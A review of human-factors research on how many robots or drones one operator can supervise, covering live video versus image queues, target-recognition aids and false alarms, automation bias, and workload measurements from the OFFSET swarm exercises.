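The 70 missed views must include repeated views of the same victims, because 730 square metres would contain only about 21 people at the building's average density. An operator who missed a victim on one robot's camera might therefore have another chance when a different robot passed. Still, missed views rose by 62% while the explored area rose by only 14%. Wang and colleagues suggest that robots in constant motion may show several victims at once, and that the other teams had fewer victims to miss because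 they had idle robots.

### Less steering, more reorientation

Operators whose robots navigated automatically took about 13 seconds longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot. They had not chosen the robot's route, so they had to work out from the map where it was and which way it faced. Automatic navigation therefore freed them from planning routes but required them to spend more attention on reorienting themselves.

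The other timings complicate this account. Across all 60 teams, people with automatic paths marked victims sooner after they first appeared on camera, even though they took longer to mark them after selecting the robot. They evidently noticed victims sooner. Lewis and Sycara think automation changed how people worked. Those who set waypoints spent more time on the map and knew where their robots were, while those with automatic paths spent more time on the pictures.

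*Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) suggests that automatic path planning may weaken situation awareness. However, people marked victims' positions more accurately with automatic paths, possibly because they could give each mark more attention and time.

The pairs who shared their robots also had to decide how to organise control of them. With automatic paths, 8 of the 15 pairs ran all 24 robots jointly and 3 divided them, while with waypoints 3 ran them jointly and 9 divided them. Pairs that worked jointly found more victims and marked them more accurately, but also missed more views. Since the pairs chose their own arrangement, the better results may reflect more capable pairs preferring to work jointly.

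Sharing robots also caused confusion. People later deleted nearly half of the marks made by pairs who shared robots, compared with about 16% of the marks made when each person had separate robots. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier comparison by the same researchers that used only waypoint control. In that comparison, people with separate robots explored more ground but did not find more victims.

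### Why people miss what a live camera shows

A live video feed shows a victim only while the robot is passing. An operator who glances at twelve feeds in turn, for two seconds each, returns to each feed every 24 seconds. If a victim is in view for 12 seconds, she has only about an even chance of looking at that feed in time. With four feeds, she would return every 8 seconds and would always look at least once while the victim was in view.

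Finding a victim makes the operator more likely to miss others, because she stops glancing around while she marks the position. If each mark takes 30 seconds, an operator who marks nine victims in 15 minutes spends four and a half of those minutes marking, while the other eleven robots keep moving. She therefore misses more victims in a building with many of them, both because there are more to miss and because she spends more time looking away.

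Several cameras may also show the same place from different angles. If one robot shows a person's legs through a doorway and another shows an arm behind a desk, the operator has to work out whether they belong to one victim or two. Lewis and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from overload. The operator could mark the same victim twice even with unlimited time to watch every feed.

These problems appear with fairly small teams. According to Lewis and colleagues, live video begins to exceed an operator's abilities at well below ten cameras. Murray's *Human-Machine Interaction with Multiple Autonomous Sensors* describes a similar change in security work, where automation turns people who used to patrol and inspect into passive monitors of remote sensors.

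### Pictures that wait for the operator

An operator doesn't need live video to find victims who stay in one place. The study used an idea from planetary exploration, where radio delays and limited bandwidth make live driving impractical. The operator sent each robot to a chosen place, where it stopped, turned its camera and stored a panorama. An icon on the map marked where each panorama was taken, and the operator could open it when she had time.

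In the first test, 21 people used four robots each and found about five victims with live video, compared with about four with panoramas. The researchers suspected that four robots were too few to show the advantage of panoramas, so they tested a new panorama group with 4, 8 and 12 robots and compared it with the earlier whole-task group, which had used live video. The panorama group found 5.36 victims with four robots, 5.50 with eight and 4.71 with twelve. The live-video group found about one and a half more victims than the panorama group with eight robots, and about the same number with twelve, where the researchers had expected panoramas to help most.

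The failure makes sense if navigation was still the limit. Panorama users had to set every waypoint and choose the angles each camera should cover, which took time that stored pictures could not save. The system also discarded everything the cameras captured between stops. Turning the camera took time, so users often requested only part of the full circle.

Accounts of the panorama tests differ on accuracy. Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, found that people located victims more accurately with live video, and Lewis and Sycara say the same. In a later review, Lewis and colleagues reported no difference in either experiment. If the difference is real, it may arise because someone with live video can drive closer to a victim before marking the position.

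### A queue of useful images

Wang, Kolling and colleagues, in *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, combined stored pictures with automatic navigation. Their "image queue" saves every frame from every robot, together with the robot's position and a laser scan. For each frame, software uses the map to calculate how much floor is visible. It ranks the frames by

usefulness = area visible in the frame − any part of that area the operator has already seen

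and shows the most useful ones first. Suppose one frame covers 30 square metres. A second covers 20, of which 15 are also in the first, while a third covers 10 that no other frame shows. Once the operator has viewed the first frame, the third is worth 10 and the second only 5, so the third comes next. If she thinks she can see a victim, she can call up other pictures taken nearby to find a better angle.

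In tests of the system after 15 minutes of exploration, the ten best frames showed 70% of the area covered, and the best hundred showed 90%. At 15 seconds per frame, an operator could view ten frames in two and a half minutes and a hundred in 25 minutes. Seeing 90% of that area instead of 70% would therefore take ten times as long, with the same number of robots.

In the main experiment, 32 participants each used both displays for 15 minutes with 12 robots that explored by themselves. The building covered 5,026 square metres and contained 100 victims, and participants explored about a fifth of it. In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 people, using software that also moved images with likely victims up the queue.

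| | Live video, first experiment | Image queue, first experiment | Live video, second experiment | Image queue, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.10 | 8.51 | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| Victims on camera but missed | 9.34 | 7.48 | 8.67 | 7.17 |
| Times the operator took over a robot | 21.2 | 5.0 | 16.1 | 0.9 |

The live-video results come closest to filling the gap in the comparison of nine studies. Software steered the robots, with occasional help when one got stuck, and the operator searched for victims unaided. With twelve robots, exploration continued and she kept finding people, but she missed about half of the victims that appeared on camera. Twelve would therefore be within her capacity if the mission required finding only half of those victims, but not if it required 80%.

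The queue significantly reduced the number of missed victims in both experiments, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. In the first experiment, about 16.0 victims appeared on camera with the queue, compared with 18.4 with live video, counting both found and missed. If people had missed the same share with the queue as with live video, misses would still have fallen from 9.3 to 8.1. Wang and colleagues observed 7.5. The share found rose only from 49% to 53% in the first experiment and from 51% to 55% in the second. It is unclear why fewer victims appeared on camera, since the explored areas did not differ significantly.

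These percentages may also understate how well people searched the images they saw. Lewis and colleagues point out that the misses with the queue may include victims whose images never reached the operator. The software that chose the images may therefore have caused some of the remaining errors.

The clearest change was that people took over robots less often with the queue. With live video, they often took over a robot to work out which one a picture came from and where it was pointing, or to stop beside a victim. The queue showed each image's position on the map. In the first experiment, workload was lower with the queue and people made fewer false marks, about 1 compared with 2.4 with live video. The second experiment found no overall difference in workload or false marks between the two.

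### Adding vehicles without adding work

In principle, a queue should scale to larger teams better than live video does. More robots would give the software more frames to choose from, so the operator could see better images without having to view more of them. But both queue experiments used twelve robots throughout, so neither tested this.

A related experiment with drones did vary the number. Its display, called SUAVE, pasted frames from the drones' cameras onto a three-dimensional model of the terrain, which the operator could inspect at her own pace. Twelve people used it first with 11 drones and then with 22. They marked targets more precisely than with live video, but doubling the number of drones had no effect on their performance. Practice should, if anything, have helped them in the later, 22-drone test. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments had yet shown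 the expected advantage for larger teams.

### Counting images instead of vehicles

Wang and colleagues propose organising the work like a call centre. Some people would free stuck robots and handle other alarms, while others would examine images from any robot in the fleet. Lewis and colleagues call the idea plausible but untested. Because operators would no longer be assigned particular vehicles, anyone planning staffing would need to know how many images arrive and how long each takes to examine.

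Suppose a search produces 1,000 images worth viewing and each takes 15 seconds to view. An analyst who is busy 70% of the time can view 168 an hour, so the search needs about six hours of analysts' time. As with the trucks in the valley, this total does not depend on the number of vehicles if they cover the same ground, but more vehicles produce the images sooner. If ten vehicles take an hour, six analysts can keep up with them. If forty vehicles finish in 15 minutes, keeping up takes 24 analysts, although six could still view all the images within an hour.

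Wang, Lewis and Chien put the team needed to operate one Predator at three people, while *Automation Architecture* puts it at two. An air force could not use either figure to work out how many analysts it needs, because that depends on how much footage there is, how hard it is to interpret and how quickly a commander needs the answer.

Images or targets per hour are a more useful measure of an operator's capacity than the number of vehicles when the vehicles seldom need help and their pictures can wait. Both conditions largely held in the second queue experiment, where people took over one of their twelve robots less than once per session. Where robots get stuck every few minutes, the number of vehicles still matters, because each one adds work no matter how few of its pictures anyone examines.

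An analyst who sees only a series of separate images also loses the overall view of the search. Wang and colleagues warn that such analysts would find it hard to detect errors caused by interactions between tasks. For example, if a robot's position estimate has drifted so that its pictures appear in the wrong room on the map, an operator following that robot might notice that it seemed to pass through a wall. An analyst who saw one picture from it would have little reason to doubt the position.

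The victims in these experiments also lay still, so a ten-minute-old picture was as useful as a live one. An old picture of a moving truck shows only where the truck used to be. Someone has to watch the live feed to follow it, so the number of cameras per person still matters for that job.

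## Can automatic target recognition raise the limit further?

An operator could handle images from many more vehicles if software screened them first. A recognition aid is software that marks possible targets in sensor images, a technology armed forces usually call automatic target recognition. With an aid, the operator opens only the marked images and decides whether each mark is right, instead of searching every image.

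### Checking 59 images instead of 1,000

Suppose a group of drones takes 1,000 images, 10 of which contain a target. The aid marks 90% of those 10 and mistakenly marks 5% of the rest.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Images without a target | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| All images | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The operator checks about 59 images instead of 1,000. At 15 seconds per image, this cuts her work from more than four hours to about 15 minutes. Only about 15% of those 59 images contain a target, and she never sees the one target that the aid missed.

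As in the staffing example, she can view 168 images an hour at that pace. If each drone takes 100 images an hour, she can keep up with one drone by viewing every image, or with 28 by viewing only the marked ones. But a marked image may take longer, because she may want to compare it with pictures from other angles. At a minute per check, she can keep up with seven drones.

Doubling the number of drones and the amount of similar ground they photograph would double the operator's checks to about 117 for 2,000 images, with two targets missed. She can handle more drones with the aid, but each one still adds to her work.

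When targets are rare, the number of drones the operator can handle depends almost entirely on how many false marks the aid makes. Halving the false marks would save her about 25 checks, while finding every target would give her one more image to check.

Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the aid's threshold, which is how closely an object must resemble a target before the aid marks it. They often set it low because they consider a missed target worse than a wasted check. With invented figures, the trade might look like this:

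| Threshold | Targets found | False marks | Images to check | Share of checks that show a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 of 10 | 1% of the rest | 17 | 41% |
| Medium | 9 of 10 | 5% of the rest | 59 | 15% |
| Low | 10 of 10 | 20% of the rest | 208 | 5% |

Researchers usually report an aid's reliability, the share of all its judgments that are correct. At the medium threshold, the aid correctly judges 9 images with targets and 940.5 without, so it is 95% reliable, yet 85% of its marks are wrong. Reliability alone is therefore a poor guide to how much checking the operator will have to do.

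### Why false alarms and misses do different harm

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two kinds of error in a laboratory task that used a gauge instead of images. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a ball from drifting across the screen while they monitored the gauge below it. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to add thousands from a bar to hundreds from a needle, then check whether the total was within a range that changed every 30 seconds. The total left that range in half of the 80 scored trials.

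A quarter of the students had no aid. The others heard a recorded voice when the aid classified the gauge as out of range. One group's aid was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
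|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (0 = guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no aid. They took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid missed failures did not do significantly worse than unaided students, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

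The experiment tested Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not checking the gauge while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, so people respond late or ignore the alarm. Misses reduce only reliance, so people keep looking at the gauge and neglect their other task.

The misses had the effect the theory predicts, but the false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Before any alarm sounded in a trial, students with the false-alarm aid had an average tracking error of 243, against 182 for those whose aid missed failures and about 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they kept checking it. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so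 the experiment shows that false alarms did more harm than misses on the gauge task, but it does not show that they did more harm to tracking.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that the extra alarms were themselves distracting. They also point out that people notice a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss only later or never. After many false alarms, someone may therefore decide that the whole system is bad, without considering which of its judgments are trustworthy.

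The students could make up for the aid's misses because they could look at the gauge whenever they liked, but an operator who receives only the marked images has no way to find the targets the aid missed. The mild effect of misses in the experiment therefore does not show that misses would matter little with an aid that hides everything it does not mark.

False alarms would also be more common in a search for rare targets. Even the aid with false alarms was right in 40 of its 72 spoken alerts (56%), compared with 15% of the marks in the image example. If only one image in 1,000 contained a target, the operator would have to check about 51 marked images for each target. But checking marked images would be her main job, so each false mark might distract her less than an alarm about something else.

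### Aids that search for targets

*Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) describes another experiment, in which the aid did search for targets. People using a drone simulator looked for military targets at the same time as the aid. The search was very difficult, and they also had a second task. The researchers varied the aid's threshold and which task people were meant to prioritize.

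An aid that was 60% reliable still improved performance. This seems to conflict with an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than none. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a report for the US Army, cites that figure as a crossover point. The difficulty of the search may explain the difference, since someone who would find few targets alone can benefit even from a poor aid. If so, designers can't judge whether an aid is worth having from its reliability alone.

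People did worse when they focused on an aid that was prone to false alarms. Training operators to take every mark seriously could therefore worsen their performance if most of the marks are wrong.

An aid for one task can also affect an unrelated search. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), participants flew a simulated drone, watched the ground and monitored the aircraft's systems with an automated aid. They spent less time looking at the ground when the aid tended to miss failures, and were slower to look at the systems after an alert when it tended to give false alarms. Dixon and colleagues also report that, in eye-tracking data from the same study, frequent false alarms drew attention to the systems and away from other tasks.

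Levinthal and Wickens extended this work to several aircraft by giving people two or four simulated drones and either no aid, a 90% reliable aid, or a 60% reliable aid that was prone to one kind of error. People were less efficient with four drones than with two, and the aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than the others did. This supports the view that false alarms are the more harmful error when one person supervises several vehicles, but the experiment did not measure the largest number of drones an operator could manage with each aid.

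The general rule has exceptions. Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and Terrence in which people who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did worse when the aid gave false alarms, because they stopped using it. People who rated themselves as poor at controlling their attention did worse when the aid missed targets, because they relied on it too much. In an experiment by Lees and Lee, alarms that were justified but needed no action made people more willing to respond to later ones. Marking a friendly tank as a target may therefore damage trust less than marking a rock.

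### Where the saved time might go

Researchers who count only the targets found can miss both the drawbacks of extra vehicles and the benefit of an aid. In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) had 24 US Air Force Academy cadets supervise three drones in one eight-minute trial and five in another. The cadets had to pick out enemy tanks in a queue of images, judge proposed route changes, identify unknown aircraft and respond to a status light. They had no help recognising the tanks.

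| | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Status-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Seconds to respond to a route change | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Seconds to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 | 11.9 |

The two extra drones did not change the share of tanks found, but the cadets did worse on the other three tasks. They had instructions to prioritize unknown aircraft and route changes over the images, yet they became slower at both. A recognition aid might not have raised the 92% by much, but it could still have helped by giving the cadets more time for the other tasks, much as the autopilot in the two-drone experiment helped pilots find bunkers.

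Nelson and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that an emergency such as a fire on board one drone could reduce the number of drones one operator can justifiably supervise to two or three. A recognition aid would save the operator time on the images she would otherwise neglect during the emergency, but not on dealing with the fire.

### Accepting marks without checking them

Operators who trust an aid too much have the opposite problem, like those in Dunlap's combat-aircraft simulations who came to accept proposals automatically. The habit is easy to understand, because if 19 proposals out of 20 are right, an operator who checks all 20 will find nothing to correct in 19 of them.

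This form of automation bias can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 of 100 proposals and the operator catches 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. A better aid is wrong in only 2 of 100, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only a fifth of its errors, so 1.6 get through on average. The better aid makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 20%.

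The figures are invented, but Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which people showed the same tendency to rely too much on highly accurate aids when those aids were wrong. In a simulation by Manzey and colleagues, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated system. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people relied too much on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. An operator may therefore check each mark less carefully as she supervises more vehicles, even if the aid stays the same.

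When a display shows the aid's answer also affects how much the operator relies on it. Dzindolet and colleagues showed people scenes and the verdicts of a target recognition device. People who saw the verdict with the scene tended to rely on it too much, while those who had to decide first tended to keep their own answer, even when the device was more likely to be right. Deciding first might protect the operator from the aid's errors, but she would have to search the image herself, which would take up the time the aid was meant to save.

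People can also reject a target detection aid that they know is better than they are. In a study by Beck and colleagues, 84% of participants who knew the aid was better still tended not to use it. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a wish to keep control of the decision. Performance feedback combined with scenario-based training reduced this tendency.

The Patriot missile crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto a decision, while people in Ruff's experiments took about 12 seconds to check one image. The comparison is rough because air-defence crews work from radar, but at that pace they would have had time to examine only one doubtful decision. *Automation Architecture* argues that the crews' failure to veto is unsurprising under the added stress of combat, because people in laboratory studies often approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

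Longer time limits do not guarantee careful checks either. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation by Olson and Sarter in which airline pilots had to approve each action before the automation carried it out. Under time pressure, the pilots often failed to notice conflicts before giving approval, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar ground

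Dixon and colleagues decided in advance when the aid in their experiment would be wrong. Such experiments show how people respond to errors, not how often recognition software makes them in the field. A working aid's error rates also depend on the scene, so a score from one set of pictures may not apply to another.

Different kinds of difficulty affect the operator differently. The table below uses the same 1,000 images and changes one condition at a time. The figures are again invented.

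| Condition | Targets found | Images to check |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 of 10 | 59 |
| Camouflage cuts the share of targets found to 50% | 5 of 10 | 55 |
| Forty of the empty images now contain a decoy, and the aid marks all forty | 9 of 10 | 97 |
| On unfamiliar ground, the aid marks 20% of images without a target | 9 of 10 | 207 |

Camouflage is the hardest of these to notice because the operator has slightly less work than before, even though half of the targets are now missing from the marked images. On unfamiliar ground, a sudden, large increase in marks at least warns her that something is wrong.

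To detect the effect of camouflage, she would have to look at some images the aid did not mark. If she viewed 100 of them at random, she would have about a 43% chance of seeing at least one of the five missed targets. At 15 seconds per image, that would take 25 minutes, longer than checking all the marked images. An aid that ranks images instead of hiding them, like the one in the second image-queue experiment, makes such checks easier but no faster.

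Decoys can take up far more of an operator's time than ordinary false marks because they are designed to look like targets. Suppose the operator needs a minute to judge a target or a decoy but only 15 seconds to dismiss an ordinary false mark. The original example then takes her about 21 minutes, and adding 40 convincing decoys raises that to 61. An enemy could therefore use those decoys to cut the number of drones she can handle to about a third.

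### Would perfect recognition remove the limit?

One argument that recognition software could remove the limit is that much of the operator's work comes from the aid's mistakes. If the aid marked every target and nothing else, she would have to check 10 of 1,000 images instead of 59. Human searchers are also not a high standard to beat. People watching live video from twelve self-steering robots missed about half of the victims that appeared on camera.

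A human check can also make the result worse. If the aid finds 90% of the targets and the operator wrongly rejects 10% of its correct marks, together they find only 81% of the targets. Where a wrong mark does little harm, it may be better to let the software act alone. The estimate of eight search munitions per operator already assumed this.

The opposing view is that recognition is only part of identification. Even if an aid correctly marks a truck on the bridge, the operator still has to make mission-management decisions about whether it is the truck the commander asked about, who is near it, and whether the orders have changed since the drone took off.

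The gain from a perfect aid depends mainly on how long the operator needs to deal with a real target. Suppose she can dismiss a false mark in 15 seconds in both of these missions.

| | Time for each genuine find | Total with the original aid | Total with a perfect aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for lost hikers | 15 seconds | 15 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Identification before a strike | 5 minutes | 57 minutes | 50 minutes |

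A perfect recognition aid would let one operator handle about six times as many images in the search for hikers, but only about 15% more before a strike, because there she already spends most of her time on real targets. Better recognition would soon stop raising the limit in strike missions, just as better steering stopped raising it once the operator no longer had to steer.

She could shorten the five minutes by checking less carefully, but small error rates matter when most marks are false. If she accepts 95% of the aid's nine correct marks and only 5% of its 49.5 false ones, she confirms about 8.6 real targets and 2.5 false ones, so more than a fifth of the targets she confirms are false. In a rescue, these errors might send a team to the wrong hillside twice. Before a strike, they would be a reason to spend more time on each image, which reduces the number of vehicles she can supervise.

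Software might take over some of the work of gathering context, for example by showing the latest orders, the positions of friendly forces and earlier pictures of the same truck next to the marked image. That might cut the five minutes per identification to three, so ten identifications would take 30 minutes instead of 50. But if a commander requires a person to answer for each strike, that person needs enough time to understand the evidence and reject it if necessary. The experiments on automation bias suggest that approval under time pressure is a poor substitute for such a review, so the more convincing view is that human judgment remains the limit for strikes.

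An identification can also go out of date. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, participants supervised an air vehicle and a ground vehicle in a simulated reconnaissance mission. They also had to notice when the map symbol for a target they had already found changed position. Chen and colleagues report that participants noticed few of these changes, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. An alert could draw the operator's attention to a target that moves, but she would then have to decide whether her earlier identification still held, which would leave less time for new images.

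## Can one command to a whole group replace supervision of each vehicle?

The figure of a hundred vehicles comes from the OFFSET exercises, in which the swarm commander hardly ever had to identify a target from an image. DARPA stuck AprilTags, printed patterns similar to QR codes, on walls, roofs and boxes around the training site to represent things such as hostile fighters, bombs and clues. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software put an icon for what it represented on the commander's map. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary image recognition would probably make more errors, which might add to the commander's workload. The exercises therefore tested mission-level control with most of the judgment tasks removed.

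### From one order to many flight paths

The team did much of the planning before launch, building a mission plan from tactics such as surveying a building, cordoning off an area or exploring a building's interior, and testing it in a simulator. Once the real vehicles were switched on in the launch area, software assigned them to roles in the plan. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the plan above a miniature model of the town, with red buttons that each started one part of the plan. In a typical plan, the vehicles first gathered information across the town, then located an important target and finally secured it.

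The commander could also issue single tactics during the mission. To survey a building, for example:

1. She points at the building in the model and chooses the tactic. She can also draw an area on the map and change the default settings.
2. A central program called the dispatcher picks nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. For this tactic it needs drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
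3. Each vehicle plans its own path and changes it when it meets an obstacle.
4. If a drone's battery runs low, another drone takes its place.
5. Drones that have finished fly back to the launch area, while ground robots wait where they are for a new order.

The operator could instead name the vehicles herself, or give the order to every vehicle with a particular label. This gave her more control but took longer.

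The US Air Force's IMPACT control station applies the same idea to a smaller team. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) describes how one operator directs a mix of vehicles with "play" commands while software assigns them, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. In the test mission, the operator defended a simulated military base with about a dozen air, ground and surface vehicles. The evaluation was favourable, but the results may not hold for a hundred vehicles.

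### The work that still grows

The number of group orders depends on how many decisions the mission requires, so it can stay the same as the group grows. But each vehicle can still get stuck, break down or do something unexpected, and more vehicles mean more of these exceptions. As a rough estimate,

capacity = (available attention − time for group orders) ÷ time for exceptions per vehicle

Suppose the commander has 420 of every 600 seconds available, as in the earlier examples, and spends 120 of them on group orders. That leaves 300 seconds to help individual vehicles. If each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help once every 100 minutes, it takes up an average of 3 seconds in every 600, so she can supervise 100 vehicles. If each needs help every 50 minutes, she can supervise 50. If each needs it every ten minutes, she can supervise only ten, although group orders still take 120 seconds.

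Automatic replacement matters for the same reason. A hundred drones with 20-minute batteries need five replacements a minute. If the commander had to order each replacement and each order took ten seconds, she would spend 50 seconds of every minute ordering them.

The estimate uses averages, so it works badly for a fault that affects the whole group. If the radio network fails, a hundred vehicles drop out of contact at once, and the commander may be unable to give any orders.

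Reports from the vehicles can also multiply. The OFFSET software showed only the most relevant tags unless the commander asked for more, so more sightings didn't necessarily give the commander more to read. Changes of plan were harder to handle because the commander couldn't edit the prepared plan during a mission and had to respond to new information by issuing new tactics one at a time.

An operator who never intervened would have time for a very large group, but the group would probably do worse. In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a network of vehicles that could divide up a search-and-track mission by themselves. People who guided the planning software improved the network's performance by up to 50%, though they did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast,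 precise calculation.

### How many vehicles at Fort Campbell?

Adams and colleagues studied one of OFFSET's two main teams during the final exercise in November 2021. They collected workload data in 12 of the team's 20 sessions. Four of the 12 took place in a hotel conference room because of rain and used only simulated vehicles. The other eight used real vehicles at the training site, often with simulated ones added. Sessions lasted 1 to 3.5 hours.

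Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week using its virtual-reality interface.

Three sessions show how much the number of vehicles depends on what one counts.

| Session | Vehicles available | Vehicles used | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 91 real, later joined by 30 simulated | 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 103 different vehicles once simulated ones joined | 1 |
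| 17 November, midday | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated, depending on the time | More than 100 simulated vehicles with orders at the same time | 1 |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 real, later joined by 50 simulated | 110 different vehicles | 2 |

One commander therefore had more than a hundred simulated vehicles under orders at once. These always carried out their orders and never blocked one another, so they caused fewer exceptions than real vehicles. The count of 74 real vehicles on 16 November covers 35 minutes, during which many flew more than once, so fewer would have been active at any given moment.

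Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions up to 250 vehicles deployed at once. No session in the workload study had one person in charge of that many.

The commander also had help with more than the batteries and repairs described earlier. One team member decided which plan or tactic to use and passed on instructions, such as to survey a particular building. Another person set up the dispatcher, safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, and the researcher running the workload study relayed radio messages. It is accurate to say that one person gave the vehicles their orders, but someone else did part of the mission management.

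### Measuring the commander's workload

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded the pitch, volume and speed of speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every ten minutes, the commander rated workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

The workload algorithm calculated averages and trends from 30 seconds of sensor data. Separate neural networks used these to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The algorithm then added a value for visual workload and combined the five into a score from 0 to 100, updated every five seconds. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and scores of 25 or less as underload.

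By this measure, the commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 sessions, and the longest unbroken period lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The algorithm never detected underload.

The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average value for visual workload throughout. A crowded display therefore could not raise the score, although crowding is one of the first things one would want to detect with a hundred vehicles. The noise meter also kept failing. It worked in only five sessions, and 22% of its readings in those sessions were usable. The researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn from around the average.

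Other errors probably pushed the score up. Stress raises heart rate, and the algorithm sometimes counted this as heavy physical work, although the commanders were just standing in a room with two hand controllers. The neural networks came from a laboratory task in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft, so the threshold of 60 may not mean the same thing for a swarm. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the algorithm's estimates averaged 47.

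### What overloaded the commanders

The longest overload came on 17 November, when almost nothing was flying. The mobile network linking the vehicles kept failing, and the team had restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to issue tactics, but they did not go through. Another long overload, lasting 3 minutes 35 seconds, came the day before, as the same commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

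That second session also produced the highest score, 70, seven minutes after it began. Some drones were stuck over the launch area and others were coming back. Although a group order had sent them all out, the commander had to check the returning drones individually to find out whether they had finished their task or been "neutralised", the exercise's term for a vehicle disabled by a simulated enemy or bomb.

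Visitors watched the first 35 minutes of that session, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander therefore stepped in early and issued extra tactics, rather than waiting as usual for blocked vehicles to find their own way out. The score was in the overload range for 16% of the estimates while the visitors were there and 5% afterwards. The commander's stress rating was at its maximum shortly before the start, so the pressure of being watched may account for part of the difference.

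The commanders complained most about having to choose vehicles by hand. When real and simulated drones were both available, the dispatcher assigned them without regard for which kind should fly. On one occasion, a commander had to pick only the simulated drones from the staging area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people working there. The commander was back to controlling vehicles individually, with far too many to handle that way, and described feeling "red lined" when the automatic selection couldn't be trusted and the tactics kept coming.

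Precise positioning caused a similar problem. To disable some simulated threats, a ground robot had to get within about two feet of a chosen spot, and the commander had to allow for errors in both the map and the robot's position. Some threats required several vehicles at once. Radio messages from colleagues also added to the workload, especially when someone switched quickly between asking for information and giving new instructions.

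At times the commander's picture of the swarm was at least half a minute out of date. The commander kept issuing orders without knowing where the vehicles were, and later called this "flying blind". The workload score doesn't measure how much the results of those orders depended on luck.

### Does the number of vehicles explain the overload?

The results from the commander who ran six of the measured sessions alone suggest that it doesn't, or at least not by itself.

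| Session | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 18:00 | 17, then 93 simulated | 0% |
| 13 November | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus some simulated | 0.5% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |

The session with the most overload had only 26 vehicles, all simulated, and its commander had been overloaded much less often with 80 vehicles earlier that day. This fits the idea that workload comes more from orders and exceptions than from the size of the group. However, the missions, the weather and which sensors worked all changed between sessions, so these six results cannot establish it. In a proper test, the same commander would repeat one mission with 25, 50 and 100 vehicles.

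Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. Their study shows that a trained person can launch and direct about a hundred vehicles in difficult conditions, which is impressive given the wind on 17 November, when some of the older drones fell out of the sky. It is weaker evidence that one person should command that many. The operators were two developers of the system, so their results are a poor guide to how well soldiers would do after an ordinary training course. The paper also doesn't report what share of the tags the swarm found or missed, so the swarm's performance can't be compared with a stated standard.

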